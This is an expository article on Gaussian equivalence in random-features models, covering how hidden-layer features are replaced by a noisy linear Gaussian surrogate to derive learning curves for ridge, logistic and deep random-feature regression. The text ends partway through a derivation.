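# Gaussian Equivalence of Hidden-Layer Features: When It Predicts Learning Curves and When It Fails

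## Learning curves and the Gaussian replacement of hidden-layer features

The hidden layers of a neural network transform an input, a list of $d$ numbers such as the pixel values of an image, into a list of $p$ activations. This transformation is a function $\varphi$ from $\mathbb{R}^d$ to $\mathbb{R}^p$, called the feature map. The last layer, called the readout, takes a weighted sum of these activations. Its $p$ weights form a vector $w$, and its output on an input $x$ is the score, $w\cdot\varphi(x)$. A regression model outputs the score itself, and a two-class classifier outputs its sign.

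Ordinary training adjusts all the layers at once, which is very hard to analyze mathematically. Many theorists therefore study a simpler procedure that freezes the hidden layers and trains only the readout, much as engineers do when they take a network trained on one task and fit a new last layer for another. The most studied case is the random features model, which Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007 as a fast approximation to kernel methods (regression that compares inputs through a similarity function). Its feature map is $\varphi(x)=\sigma(Wx)$, where $W$ is a fixed matrix of random weights and $\sigma$ is an activation function applied to each entry, such as the ReLU, $\max(0,t)$.

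Training the readout on $n$ samples $(x_i,y_i)$ means solving

$$\hat w=\arg\min_w\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(y_i,\,w\cdot\varphi(x_i)\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2 .$$

The loss $\ell$ measures how badly a score fits a label. It may be the square loss or, for classification, the logistic or hinge loss. The second term is a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights. The training error is the average error of $\hat w$ on the $n$ samples, and the test error is its expected error on a fresh input. A learning curve plots either error against $n$.

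On these curves, test error sometimes rises to a peak and then falls again as the ratio of features to samples changes, an effect called double descent. For the square loss, the peak is at $p=n$. For logistic regression without a penalty, Gerace, Loureiro and colleagues (2020) found in *Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model* that the peak is at the point where a linear rule can no longer separate the two classes of training data perfectly. A theory that only bounds the error from above can easily miss such details.

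### Teacher, student and the proportional regime

To compute an error exactly, one has to say where the labels come from. Gardner and Derrida introduced the usual answer in statistical physics in the late 1980s: a fixed rule, the teacher, generates the labels, and a student tries to recover the rule from examples. In its present form the teacher has its own feature map $\varphi_t$ with $k$ features and its own weights $\theta_0$. It computes a signal and passes it through a link function $f_0$:

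$$s=\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\,\theta_0\cdot\varphi_t(x),\qquad y=f_0(s).$$

The link can be the identity for regression or the sign for classification, and it can include noise. In the oldest version of the model, teacher and student work directly on the same Gaussian input. Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*, let the two feature maps differ. This is closer to practice, because the student uses the features that the frozen layers compute, while the label may depend on something else.

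The remaining choice is how the sizes grow. Classical statistics fixes the number of parameters and lets $n$ go to infinity, while the proportional regime lets $n$, $p$ and $d$ (and $k$) go to infinity together at fixed ratios. *The spectrum of kernel random matrices* (El Karoui, 2010) reviews a standard fact that shows how large the difference is. If $p$ independent features have variance 1, every eigenvalue of their true covariance matrix equals 1. But the eigenvalues of its estimate from $n=4p$ samples spread over the interval from $(1-\sqrt{p/n})^2=0.25$ to $(1+\sqrt{p/n})^2=2.25$, however large $p$ becomes. Estimation noise therefore never averages out in the proportional regime, and the learning curve keeps a definite shape as a function of $n/p$.

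### Why an exact curve is hard to derive

Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, name two obstacles. One is that $\hat w$ is defined only implicitly, as the solution of an optimisation problem with $p$ unknowns. The square loss with a ridge penalty allows an explicit formula, but the logistic and hinge losses do not. The other is that $\hat w$ depends on every training sample at once, so even the square-loss formula contains the inverse of a large random matrix.

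The second obstacle is that the activations depend on one another. All $p$ of them are functions of the same $d$ inputs, so when $p>d$ the feature vectors of a random layer lie on a curved $d$-dimensional surface inside $\mathbb{R}^p$. Two ReLU neurons with opposite weights are never active on the same input, and their covariance only partly captures this.

Gaussian features make both problems manageable. A Gaussian vector's mean and covariance determine its distribution, so there is no curved surface to keep track of. For the optimisation problem, there are several well-developed tools, including Gaussian comparison inequalities, the replica method of statistical physics and an algorithm called approximate message passing. The comparison inequalities replace a minimisation involving a random matrix with one involving only two random vectors. According to *Characterization of Gaussian Universality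 Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues, 2026), the different methods lead to essentially the same system of equations when the data are Gaussian. That system has only a few scalar unknowns, whatever the size of $p$, and its solution gives the learning curve.

### What exactly gets replaced

The replacement concerns the signal and the student features together. Collect them into one vector $(s,\varphi(x))$ and compute its mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The Gaussian surrogate is a vector with the same two moments,

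$$(s^G,z)\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\Sigma).$$

The surrogate student trains on $z$ instead of $\varphi(x)$, with labels $y=f_0(s^G)$. The link $f_0$ is unchanged, so the labels can still be $+1$ and $-1$. Gaussian equivalence is the claim that the training and test errors of the two problems agree in the limit of large dimensions. Loureiro and colleagues conjectured that this holds for "a wide class of data distributions" and feature maps, including maps learned by training. The activations themselves need not be Gaussian. ReLU activations, for example, are never negative.

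Such a claim is plausible because of an observation central to *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks* (Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues, 2020). Once the weights are fixed, the test error depends on the input only through two numbers, the teacher's signal and the student's score, so an average over a distribution in thousands of dimensions reduces to an average over those two numbers. If they are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, their variances and covariance determine the test error.

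Joint Gaussianity matters because Gaussian student features alone don't determine how those features relate to the labels, and two problems with identical student features can have very different errors. Even matching the covariance between signal and features may not be enough. Suppose the student has a single standard Gaussian feature $g$, and the teacher's signal is $g$ with its sign flipped at random with probability $1/4$. The signal is also a standard Gaussian, and its correlation with $g$ is $1/2$, but the pair is not jointly Gaussian because the two always have the same absolute value. With plenty of data and the square loss, the student learns the weight $1/2$ and has a mean squared error of 0.75, the same as the Gaussian surrogate. If the teacher and student output only signs, the true student is wrong one time in four, whenever the flip occurs. The Gaussian surrogate is wrong one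 time in three, because the error rate for a jointly Gaussian pair with correlation $r$ is $\arccos(r)/\pi$.

Wen and colleagues point out that the surrogate depends on how the label is split into a signal and a link, and that the same data may allow several splits. For example, suppose the label is $y=t^2-1$, where $t$ is the projection of a Gaussian input on one direction, and all student features are even functions of the input. If $t$ is the signal and squaring belongs to the link, the signal has zero covariance with every feature, so the surrogate student can learn nothing. If $t^2-1$ is itself the signal, the covariance is generally nonzero and the surrogate student does learn. The Gaussian surrogate is therefore defined only once a split is chosen, and Wen and colleagues fix a standard one before proving their results.

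### Performance universality and score universality

Authors use the word "universality" for several different claims. Yaakoubi and colleagues separate them, and two are needed constantly in what follows.

Performance universality means that the error is the same for the true features and the Gaussian surrogate. Yaakoubi and colleagues give an example with 30 independent features, each with a two-humped distribution, and 50 training samples. The labels are a linear function of the features plus noise. The surrogate predicted the test error correctly when they trained with the square loss, but not when they mixed in some absolute-value loss. The square loss differs because, for any given weights, the expected squared error in this model depends on the features only through their mean and covariance.

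Score universality means that the score on a fresh input is approximately Gaussian. For example, the features might be $p$ independent variables, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. If the readout gives each feature the weight $1/\sqrt p$, the score is a sum of many small independent terms, so it is nearly Gaussian by the central limit theorem. If the readout puts all its weight on the first feature, the score takes only two values. Mai and Liao (2024), in *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures*, state that score universality generally requires that the fitted weights not align with a direction in which the features vary in a non-Gaussian way.

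Gaussian scores are neither necessary nor sufficient for the surrogate to predict the error correctly. In the experiment with two-humped features and the square loss, the surrogate gave the right error although a histogram of the scores was plainly not Gaussian. Yaakoubi and colleagues explain this by splitting the fitted weights into their average over training sets and a random remainder. The remainder contributes a Gaussian term to the score, while the average contributes a term with whatever shape the features have along its direction. Their general derivation rests on a conjectured extension of the Gaussian comparison inequalities and assumes that the fitted weights are themselves close to Gaussian. In the sign-flip example, the score is exactly Gaussian but the surrogate still gives the wrong classification error because the score and the signal are not jointly Gaussian, so a bell-shaped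 histogram of scores does not guarantee a correct prediction.

### Where the idea came from

The earliest version concerned kernel matrices, which hold the pairwise similarities $f(x_i\cdot x_j/d)$ between data points that kernel methods use. El Karoui showed in 2010 that when $d$ is of the same order as $n$, such a matrix behaves almost like a linear function of the ordinary inner products. In the data models he analysed, the points lie close to a sphere and nearly at right angles to one another. The argument of $f$ is therefore close to the same constant for every pair of distinct points, and a smooth function is nearly linear over so small a range. El Karoui doubted that real datasets always have this geometry.

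*Nonlinear random matrix theory for deep learning* (Pennington and Worah, 2017) extended the programme to neural networks by deriving the eigenvalue distribution of the matrix of inner products between the outputs of a layer with random weights and a nonlinear activation. Montanari, Mei and others then stated the equivalent Gaussian model explicitly and used it to compute learning curves for random features.

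Images occupy a small part of pixel space. Estimates put the handwritten digits of MNIST, with 784 pixels each, on a surface of about 14 dimensions, and the small colour pictures of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values each, on one of about 35. In *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks*, Goldt, Mézard and colleagues (2019) imitated this structure with their hidden manifold model. To generate each input, they draw a short Gaussian vector of hidden coordinates, mix it linearly and pass it through a nonlinear function. The label depends only on the hidden coordinates. The inputs are neither Gaussian nor independent across entries, yet the numbers that enter the hidden units of the student and the teacher become jointly Gaussian in the limit, which the paper named the Gaussian Equivalence Property.

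The hidden manifold model and the random features model are mathematically the same, with the hidden coordinates corresponding to the input $x$ and the manifold data to the features. Gerace and colleagues used this correspondence to analyze a readout trained on a fixed batch of samples. They simulated a classifier with the logistic loss at $d=200$, in both the original model and its Gaussian counterpart, and both sets of results matched the theoretical curves. They derived their formula with the replica method, which is not rigorous. In 2020, Goldt and colleagues proved a Gaussian equivalence theorem with checkable conditions on the weight matrices, and conjectured that the equivalence extends to data from deep generative networks. Joint Gaussianity is fairly natural to expect when the readout weights are chosen independently of the data. Trained readout weights are harder to handle because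 they depend on the features, and Hu and Lu proved the equivalence in this case for random features with one hidden layer.

### Theories that rely on it now

Theoretical work now routinely uses the replacement, sometimes as a theorem and sometimes as an assumption. Akhtiamov, Ghane and Hassibi (2025), in *One-Bit Quantization for Random Features Models*, use it as a theorem to study the effect of rounding every hidden weight to plus or minus a constant, which cuts the memory for those weights by a factor of about 32. They show that the test error of the readout depends on the features only through their covariance, and that rounding leaves the relevant properties of that covariance unchanged in the proportional regime. Rounding therefore does not reduce accuracy in the limit. The result assumes more features than samples and a teacher that uses the same hidden layers as the student, so it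 does not show how rounding affects a fully trained network.

Oliveira and Paquette (2026) assume the Gaussian replacement in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*. Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when a strong model trained only on a weaker model's answers becomes more accurate than the weaker model. Here both are random features networks, and the strong one is wider. Stopping its training early lets it learn the target before it fits the weak model's mistakes. For ReLU features, a purely quadratic target and a weak model with $d^3$ neurons, the weak model's error shrinks like $1/d$ and the strong model's like $1/d^2$. Oliveira and Paquette derived their formulas for Gaussian feature coordinates and state that the ReLU result is conditional on real features following these formulas. Their simulations, at $d$ up to 28, agree closely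 with the formulas.

Diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise, are trained on each image many times with fresh noise each time, so their training inputs form clusters of near-copies. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) extends El Karoui's older linear approximation for kernels to such clustered inputs. The repetition adds a term to the approximation, which produces a separate group of small eigenvalues. Gradient descent first learns the directions with large eigenvalues, which carry the general structure of the data. The directions with small eigenvalues correspond to the noise on individual images, and the time needed to learn them grows with $n$. Urfin and colleagues use this growth to explain the long delay before a diffusion model starts to reproduce its training images.

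In Sobolev training, the student fits the target's gradients as well as its values, so *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (2025) replaces the activations and their derivatives jointly with Gaussian vectors. Physicists have also applied the equivalence to wide networks in which every layer learns. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) notes that these theories miss nonlinear effects that appear when a network has just about enough parameters to fit its data exactly, and that earlier work attributed this to non-Gaussian corrections.

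## How a random hidden layer becomes a noisy linear model

The Gaussian surrogate depends only on the means and covariances of the features. For a hidden layer of nonlinear neurons with random weights, a short calculation shows that these are almost the same as for a linear layer with independent noise added to each output.

Let the input $x$ consist of $d$ independent standard Gaussian numbers, and let the $p$ neurons have random weight vectors $w_1,\dots,w_p$ of length 1, which form the rows of $W$. Neuron $i$ computes $t_i=w_i\cdot x$ and outputs $\sigma(t_i)$. Every $t_i$ is a standard Gaussian variable, and the correlation between $t_i$ and $t_j$ equals the overlap $\rho_{ij}=w_i\cdot w_j$. The argument depends on these overlaps being small, which they are because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. Their overlap is typically about $1/\sqrt d$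 in size, which is 0.1 for $d=100$ and 0.01 for $d=10{,}000$.

### Three constants in place of an activation function

The Hermite polynomials begin with $\mathrm{He}_0=1$, $\mathrm{He}_1=t$, $\mathrm{He}_2=t^2-1$ and $\mathrm{He}_3=t^3-3t$. They suit Gaussian variables because polynomials of different degree are uncorrelated. If $g$ and $g'$ are standard Gaussians with correlation $\rho$, then

$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{He}_j(g)\,\mathrm{He}_k(g')]=\begin{cases}k!\,\rho^k & j=k,\\ 0 & j\neq k.\end{cases}$$

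All the usual activation functions have an expansion in these polynomials,

$$\sigma(t)=\sum_{k\ge 0}\frac{c_k}{k!}\,\mathrm{He}_k(t),\qquad c_k=\mathbb E[\sigma(g)\,\mathrm{He}_k(g)],$$

and inserting it for two neurons gives their covariance as a power series in the overlap:

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(\sigma(t_i),\sigma(t_j)\big)=\sum_{k\ge1}\frac{c_k^2}{k!}\,\rho_{ij}^{\,k}.$$

For two different neurons $\rho_{ij}$ is small, so the linear term dominates and the higher powers contribute very little. For a neuron paired with itself, $\rho_{ii}=1$ and every term counts in full. The higher-degree terms therefore add to each neuron's own variance while hardly linking it to the others, just as independent noise would. Three constants are enough to describe this:

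$$\kappa_0=\mathbb E[\sigma(g)],\qquad \kappa_1=\mathbb E[g\,\sigma(g)],\qquad \kappa_\star^2=\mathbb E[\sigma(g)^2]-\kappa_0^2-\kappa_1^2 .$$

Here $\kappa_0$ is the average output, $\kappa_1$ the slope of the best linear fit to the activation, and $\kappa_\star$ the standard deviation of what that fit misses. The surrogate for the student features is

$$z=\kappa_0\mathbf 1+\kappa_1Wx+\kappa_\star\,\xi,\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,I_p),$$

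where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones and the noise $\xi$ is independent of $x$, with a fresh draw for every input. The mean and variance of each neuron come out exactly right. So does its covariance with any linear signal $\theta_0\cdot x$, which is $\kappa_1\,w_i\cdot\theta_0$ in both models. Only the covariances between neurons are approximate, with $\kappa_1^2\rho_{ij}$ standing in for the full series.

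For the ReLU, $\kappa_0=1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.399$. Half of the Gaussian's unit variance lies on the positive side, so $\kappa_1$ and $\mathbb E[\sigma(g)^2]$ both equal $1/2$. This leaves $\kappa_\star^2=\tfrac12-\tfrac1{2\pi}-\tfrac14=\tfrac{\pi-2}{4\pi}\approx0.0908$, or $\kappa_\star\approx0.301$. Other activations differ a good deal in how much of a neuron's variance counts as noise:

| Activation | $\kappa_0$ | $\kappa_1$ | $\kappa_\star$ | Noise share of variance |
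|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.399 | 0.500 | 0.301 | 27% |
| tanh | 0 | 0.606 | 0.165 | 7% |
| sign | 0 | 0.798 | 0.603 | 36% |
| absolute value | 0.798 | 0 | 0.603 | 100% |

The last row is an extreme case because an activation that is symmetric around zero has no linear part, so its surrogate features carry no information about $x$.

### A check on two ReLU neurons

For a pair of ReLU neurons there is also an exact formula,

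$$\mathrm{Cov}=\frac{1}{2\pi}\Big[\sqrt{1-\rho^2}+\rho\,(\pi-\arccos\rho)-1\Big],$$

which gives about 0.02580 at an overlap of 0.1. The linear term alone gives $0.25\times0.1=0.0250$. The quadratic coefficient is $c_2^2/2=1/(4\pi)\approx0.0796$, so the quadratic term adds $0.0796\times0.01\approx0.0008$. The cubic term is zero for the ReLU, and the quartic term adds less than a millionth. The noisy linear model thus accounts for 97% of the covariance at this overlap, and for 99.7% at an overlap of 0.01.

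The linear term is a poor approximation when the overlap $\rho$ is near 1 or $-1$, because no power of $\rho$ is small there. For example, two neurons with opposite weights have $\rho=-1$. Independent random weights in high dimension practically never produce such a pair, but a designed or trained layer can.

### Why the leftover terms vanish

An error of 0.0008 per pair is small, but there are about $p^2/2$ pairs, so the errors can add up. Their importance depends on how much they change the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. A random symmetric $p\times p$ matrix whose entries have typical size $s$ has eigenvalues up to roughly $2s\sqrt p$. The entries of the linear term are of order $1/\sqrt d$, so its eigenvalues are of order $\sqrt{p/d}$, which stays constant in the proportional regime. The quadratic term fluctuates from pair to pair by order $1/d$, so the eigenvalues of its fluctuations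 are of order $\sqrt p/d$ and shrink to zero. For ReLU neurons with $p=d=10{,}000$, the largest of these is about 0.002 by this estimate, compared with a noise variance $\kappa_\star^2$ of 0.091. With $p=d=100$ it is about 0.02, which is no longer negligible.

The one exception comes from the quadratic term. Because $\rho_{ij}^2$ is never negative, it fluctuates around an average of $1/d$, which adds the constant $c_2^2/(2d)$ to every entry of the covariance matrix. This constant matrix has a single nonzero eigenvalue, $(c_2^2/2)(p/d)$, which does not shrink. It arises because the length of the input varies. A Gaussian vector that is longer than usual raises the output of all ReLU neurons together, which moves the features along the vector $\mathbf 1$. But the average activation $\kappa_0\mathbf 1$ already points along $\mathbf 1$ and is far larger. For the ReLU, $c_2=\kappa_0$, so the effect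 can be included in the mean term by multiplying $\kappa_0^2$ by $1+1/(2d)$. Odd activations such as tanh have $c_2=0$, so they do not produce this eigenvalue.

Matching covariances is not enough to make the two models equivalent, because the real leftovers are fixed functions of $x$, which a sufficiently flexible readout could decode. *The generalization error of random features regression* (Mei and Montanari, 2020) gives a heuristic reason why this does not happen. After rescaling, the leftovers have mean zero and variance one, and the covariance between two of them is only of order $1/d$, so they plausibly act as if independent. Limited data also makes decoding unlikely, because a general quadratic function of $d=200$ inputs has 20,100 coefficients, far more than a few hundred samples can determine. When $n$ and $p$ grow like $d^2$, the number of samples is comparable to the number of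 coefficients, and the surrogate changes.

### Only the linear part of the target is learnable

Split the target into a constant, a linear part and a remainder that is uncorrelated with every linear function of the input:

$$f(x)=\beta_0+\beta_1\cdot x+f_{\rm NL}(x).$$

Random features capture almost none of the remainder. For example, the quadratic function $(u\cdot x)^2-1$, with $u$ a fixed direction of length 1, has covariance $c_2(w_i\cdot u)^2$ with neuron $i$, which is of order $1/d$, compared with $1/\sqrt d$ for a linear target. By a rough estimate, $p$ ReLU features can recover at most a fraction $2.6\,p/d^2$ of this function's variance even with unlimited data. For $d=1{,}000$ and $p=3{,}000$, that is less than 1%.

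Mei and Montanari turned this into an exact result for ridge regression, that is, the square loss with a ridge penalty $\lambda$. They placed both the inputs and the weight vectors uniformly on a sphere, so all inputs have the same length, and added label noise of variance $\tau^2$. Write $F_1^2$ for the variance of the linear part of the target and $F_\star^2$ for that of the remainder. In the proportional regime, the test error against the noise-free target converges to

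$$F_1^2\,\mathcal B+(\tau^2+F_\star^2)\,\mathcal V+F_\star^2 .$$

The functions $\mathcal B$ (bias) and $\mathcal V$ (variance) depend on $p/d$, $n/d$, the ratio $\kappa_1/\kappa_\star$ and the rescaled penalty $\lambda/\kappa_\star^2$. The activation affects them only through $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_\star$. The nonlinear part of the target adds to the label noise during training and remains as error at test time.

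The proof treats the remainder as a random function, but the formula also worked for fixed functions in simulations with ReLU features at $d=100$ and $n=300$. Mei and Montanari used the first input coordinate, $x_1$, with variance 1, as the linear part of the target and added one of three terms with variance 0.5: label noise, the function $(x_1^2-1)/2$, or the product $x_1x_2/\sqrt2$. The test errors in the three cases were very close, as the theory predicts. An earlier theorem, which they cite, shows that as long as $p$ stays well below $d^2$, the test error never falls below $F_\star^2$, however much data is used.

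The restriction is milder for classification. If the labels are the sign of $\theta_0\cdot x$, the linear score $\theta_0\cdot x$ classifies every input correctly. A linear least-squares fit to the same labels still has a mean squared error of at least $1-2/\pi\approx0.36$, because a linear function cannot match a step.

### What the noisy linear model explains about ridge regression

In ordinary linear regression with Gaussian inputs, the peak of the double descent curve at $p=n$ comes entirely from noise in the labels. Mei and Montanari found that with random features, the peak persists even when the labels are noiseless and the target is linear, and that the bias and the variance both diverge there as the penalty goes to zero. In the surrogate, this happens because the label is an exact linear function of $x$ but the student has only noisy combinations of the entries of $x$, so the part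 of the label it cannot predict from them acts as noise.

More neurons help because they average this noise away. With unlimited data and no penalty, the formula predicts that ReLU features leave about 45% of the variance of a linear target unexplained at $p=d$, and about 4% at $p=10d$. For a fixed penalty, Mei and Montanari found that test error is lowest in the limit where $p$ is much larger than $n$, well past the point where the network can fit its training data perfectly.

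They also found that when the linear part of the target is strong enough relative to the noise, the best penalty in this very wide limit is vanishingly small. Again the feature noise explains it. For a wide layer, the inner product of the surrogate features of two samples, divided by $p$, is close to

$$\kappa_0^2+\kappa_1^2\,\frac{x_a\cdot x_b}{d}+\kappa_\star^2\,\delta_{ab},$$

where $\delta_{ab}$ is 1 if the samples are the same and 0 otherwise. The last term adds a constant to the diagonal of the matrix of inner products, exactly as a ridge penalty would. Mei and Montanari call this self-induced regularisation. If the activation already supplies more of it than the problem needs, any further penalty only does harm.

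They also proved that ridge regression with a linear target has the same limiting error on the Gaussian features $z$ as on the true random features. Other losses need a different proof, which Hu and Lu (2020) gave for a broad class of convex losses in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*. They tested the equivalence numerically at $d=200$ and $n=600$ while varying $p$, using ridge regression with ReLU features and a linear target, and logistic regression with tanh features and labels given by the sign of a linear function. In both experiments, the training and test errors, averaged over 100 trials, were already very close for the true and Gaussian features and followed the theoretical curve.

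These simulations go beyond the theorem, which assumes an odd, smooth activation such as tanh and so excludes the ReLU. Hu and Lu regard this as a limitation of their proof and expect the equivalence to hold for the ReLU as well.

For ridge regression, Latourelle-Vigeant and Paquette (2023), in *Dyson Equation for Correlated Linearizations and Test Error of Random Features Regression*, later proved an equivalence without restricting the activation or the labels, though the feature matrices must have bounded norm on average. They hold the training and test inputs fixed and treat only the weights as random, so the covariance to match is between a neuron's outputs on two inputs, taken over random draws of its weights.

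The surrogate also simplifies the design of $W$, because the feature covariance depends on the weights only through the overlaps. Practitioners had noticed that orthogonal weight vectors work better than independent Gaussian ones when random features approximate a kernel, and Gerace and colleagues recovered this advantage from their formula for test error. Orthogonal weights scale all the input directions they cover equally, whereas independent weights stretch some and shrink others by chance.

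### Several random layers

The Hermite expansion also works for a second random layer. The activations it receives from the first layer are not Gaussian, but each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of many activations, and by the central limit theorem such a sum is nearly Gaussian. The same reasoning applies to each later layer.

Let $h_0=x$ and $h_\ell=\sigma_\ell(W_\ell h_{\ell-1})$, where every weight matrix has random rows of length about 1 and every activation has mean zero, so that $\kappa_0$ drops out. Let $r_\ell$ be the variance of the weighted sums that enter layer $\ell$. The constants now depend on this variance. With $u\sim\mathcal N(0,r_\ell)$,

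$$\kappa_{1,\ell}=\frac{\mathbb E[u\,\sigma_\ell(u)]}{r_\ell},\qquad \kappa_{\star,\ell}^2=\mathbb E[\sigma_\ell(u)^2]-r_\ell\,\kappa_{1,\ell}^2,$$

and the covariance $\Omega_\ell$ of the features in layer $\ell$ follows from that of the layer before:

$$\Omega_\ell\approx\kappa_{1,\ell}^2\,W_\ell\,\Omega_{\ell-1}W_\ell^\top+\kappa_{\star,\ell}^2\,I .$$

The recursion starts from the input covariance, and $r_{\ell+1}=\mathbb E[\sigma_\ell(u)^2]$ is the variance used in the next step. A deep random network therefore has the same covariances as a deep linear network with fresh noise added in every layer. Noise from an early layer passes through all later weight matrices, so by the last layer it is correlated between neurons.

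The sign activation gives the simplest example, because its output always has variance 1. After one layer, $2/\pi\approx64\%$ of a neuron's variance is linear in the input. This falls to 41% after two layers and 26% after three, and the surrogate treats the rest as noise. The surrogate stays linear in $x$ at any depth, so adding random layers does not make the nonlinear part of the target learnable in the proportional regime.

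Cui, Krzakala and Zdeborová derived this recursion heuristically. *Deterministic equivalent and error universality of deep random features learning* (Schröder, Cui and colleagues, 2023) proved the Gaussian equivalence for deep ridge regression, assuming that the activations have mean zero and bounded slope and that the teacher uses the same hidden layers as the student. Bosch, Panahi and Hassibi obtained an overlapping result by another method at about the same time. Schröder, Cui and colleagues conjectured that the equivalence holds for any convex loss and for teachers with a different architecture, with covariances given by the recursion. Their simulations of ridge regression at $d=500$ and logistic regression at $d=1{,}200$ agreed closely with the conjectured curves.

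They also varied the depth from one to six hidden layers, each of width $4d$. The learning curves can have peaks at $n=d$ and $n=p$. Extra depth flattened the peak at $n=p$ with tanh, but flattened the peak at $n=d$ with an activation that is linear up to a cutoff and constant beyond it. The recursion suggests why. The variance of tanh activations shrinks from layer to layer, and tanh is nearly linear for small arguments, so deeper layers add little noise, which even a small ridge penalty can suppress. The clipped activation had a slope above 1, which keeps pushing signals into the cutoff, so noise builds up with depth and acts as a penalty on the linear part.

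Random weights without structure are a poor model of a trained network. In *Asymptotics of Learning with Deep Structured (Random) Features*, Schröder, Dmitriev and colleagues (2024) therefore allowed the weights entering a neuron to be correlated, with a covariance that may depend on the weights of earlier layers. They were motivated by Guth and colleagues' observation that random networks with weight statistics copied from a trained network can perform about as well as the original.

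For ridge regression, Schröder and colleagues proved that the test error depends on the feature maps only through three covariance matrices: one for the student features, one for the teacher features, and one between the two. This holds for very general feature maps with mean zero and bounded slope, including deep networks with structured weights, with an approximation error of order $1/\sqrt n$. The proof doesn't give a way to find the three matrices, so they extended the recursion to structured weights and to pairs of networks. They conjectured that the recursion is accurate at any depth, but proved it only for a student with one hidden layer and a teacher with two. Their method should work for deeper networks in principle, but the estimates quickly become tedious.

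The conjecture's predicted learning curves matched simulations at $d=1{,}000$ even when the student's weights were dependent across layers and correlated with the teacher's. The student had three hidden tanh layers. The first two shared the same weights, and the covariance of the third layer's weights depended on the first.

### Complex-valued features

Some networks for radio, acoustic and imaging signals compute with complex numbers. A single slope $\kappa_1$ is not enough for them, because a complex activation can respond linearly to both its argument $h$ and the complex conjugate $\bar h$. Kanazawa (2026), in *Widely Linear Gaussian Equivalence for Complex Random Features*, proposed the surrogate $\mu+c_1h+c_2\bar h$ plus Gaussian noise. The surrogate must also match the variances of the noise's real and imaginary parts, which may differ, and any correlation between them.

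The second response unexpectedly vanishes ($c_2=0$) when the ReLU is applied separately to the real and imaginary parts, a common choice in complex-valued networks. Kanazawa proved that the eigenvalues of the feature covariance matrix have the same limiting distribution in the true model and the surrogate, under a condition that makes $h^2$ average to zero. The corresponding claim for training and test errors is a conjecture.

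## From covariance matrices to a learning curve

The noisy linear model gives the covariances of random features, but a covariance matrix is still some way from a test error. Loureiro and colleagues supplied the missing calculation in 2021, for any convex loss and any set of covariances. Their Gaussian covariate model draws $k$ teacher features $u$ and $p$ student features $z$ together:

$$\begin{pmatrix}u\\ z\end{pmatrix}\sim\mathcal N\left(0,\begin{pmatrix}\Psi&\Phi\\ \Phi^\top&\Omega\end{pmatrix}\right),\qquad s=\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\,\theta_0\cdot u,\qquad y=f_0(s).$$

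The student trains its readout on $z$ and $y$, without access to $u$. We assume all means are zero, since an intercept in the readout can absorb nonzero means.

### What the three matrices measure

$\Psi$ is the $k\times k$ covariance matrix of the teacher features. It affects the learning curve only through the signal variance, $\rho=\theta_0^\top\Psi\theta_0/k$.

The student covariance $\Omega$ is a $p\times p$ matrix whose entries are the covariances between pairs of student features. An eigenvector of $\Omega$ with a large eigenvalue is a combination of features that varies a lot across inputs, so the readout can learn its weight from few samples.

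The cross-covariance $\Phi$ is a $k\times p$ matrix whose entries are the covariances between teacher and student features. It determines how much of the signal the student can capture, and it matters only through the vector $b=\Phi^\top\theta_0/\sqrt k$. Entry $j$ of $b$ is the covariance between the signal and student feature $j$.

With unlimited data and no penalty, minimizing the square loss gives the weights $\Omega^{-1}b$ and the error $\rho-b^\top\Omega^{-1}b$, plus any label noise. The quantity $\rho-b^\top\Omega^{-1}b$ is the variance of the part of the signal that is not a linear function of the student features, so it is zero when teacher and student share the same features.

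For random features with a linear teacher, $u$ is the input $x$, and the formulas of the noisy linear model give $\Psi=I$, $\Phi=\kappa_1W^\top$ and $\Omega=\kappa_1^2WW^\top+\kappa_\star^2I$. The same setup covers kernel regression, where all three matrices equal the diagonal matrix of kernel eigenvalues. In that case, the calculation below proves a formula that Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan conjectured in 2020.

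### Three numbers that summarise training

Let $a=\hat w\cdot z$ be the trained readout's score on a fresh input. In the Gaussian model $s$ and $a$ are jointly Gaussian, so their variances and covariance determine the test error:

$$m=\mathrm{Cov}(s,a)=\hat w\cdot b,\qquad q=\mathrm{Var}(a)=\hat w^\top\Omega\,\hat w .$$

A large $m$ means the score follows the signal. The variance $q$ also includes whatever the readout picked up from noise in its training set, so it can be large even when $m$ is small.

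The third number, $V$, measures how far a single training sample pulls its own score. Remove one sample, train on the rest, and compute the score $a$ of the removed sample. Since the readout has not seen it, $a$ behaves like a score on a fresh input. Now put the sample back and retrain. Its score moves to

$$A=\arg\min_t\ \ell(y,t)+\frac{(t-a)^2}{2V}.$$

The first term pulls the score toward the label, and the second holds it near its old value. With the square loss $\ell=\frac12(y-t)^2$, the gap between label and score shrinks by a factor of $1+V$. With the hinge loss, the score moves toward the correct side by at most $V$, stops when it reaches the margin, and does not move if it was already beyond the margin. With the logistic loss, $A$ has no closed formula but is easy to compute numerically.

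### The calculation, step by step

Diagonalising $\Omega$ gives eigenvalues $\omega_1,\dots,\omega_p$ and orthonormal eigenvectors $e_1,\dots,e_p$. Projecting the teacher onto these eigenvectors then gives the coefficients $b_i=e_i\cdot b$, after which the matrices are no longer needed.

The third step finds $V$, $q$ and $m$ by iteration. Start from a guess and compute three auxiliary numbers, called conjugates, by averaging over the Gaussian pair $(s,a)$ and any label noise:

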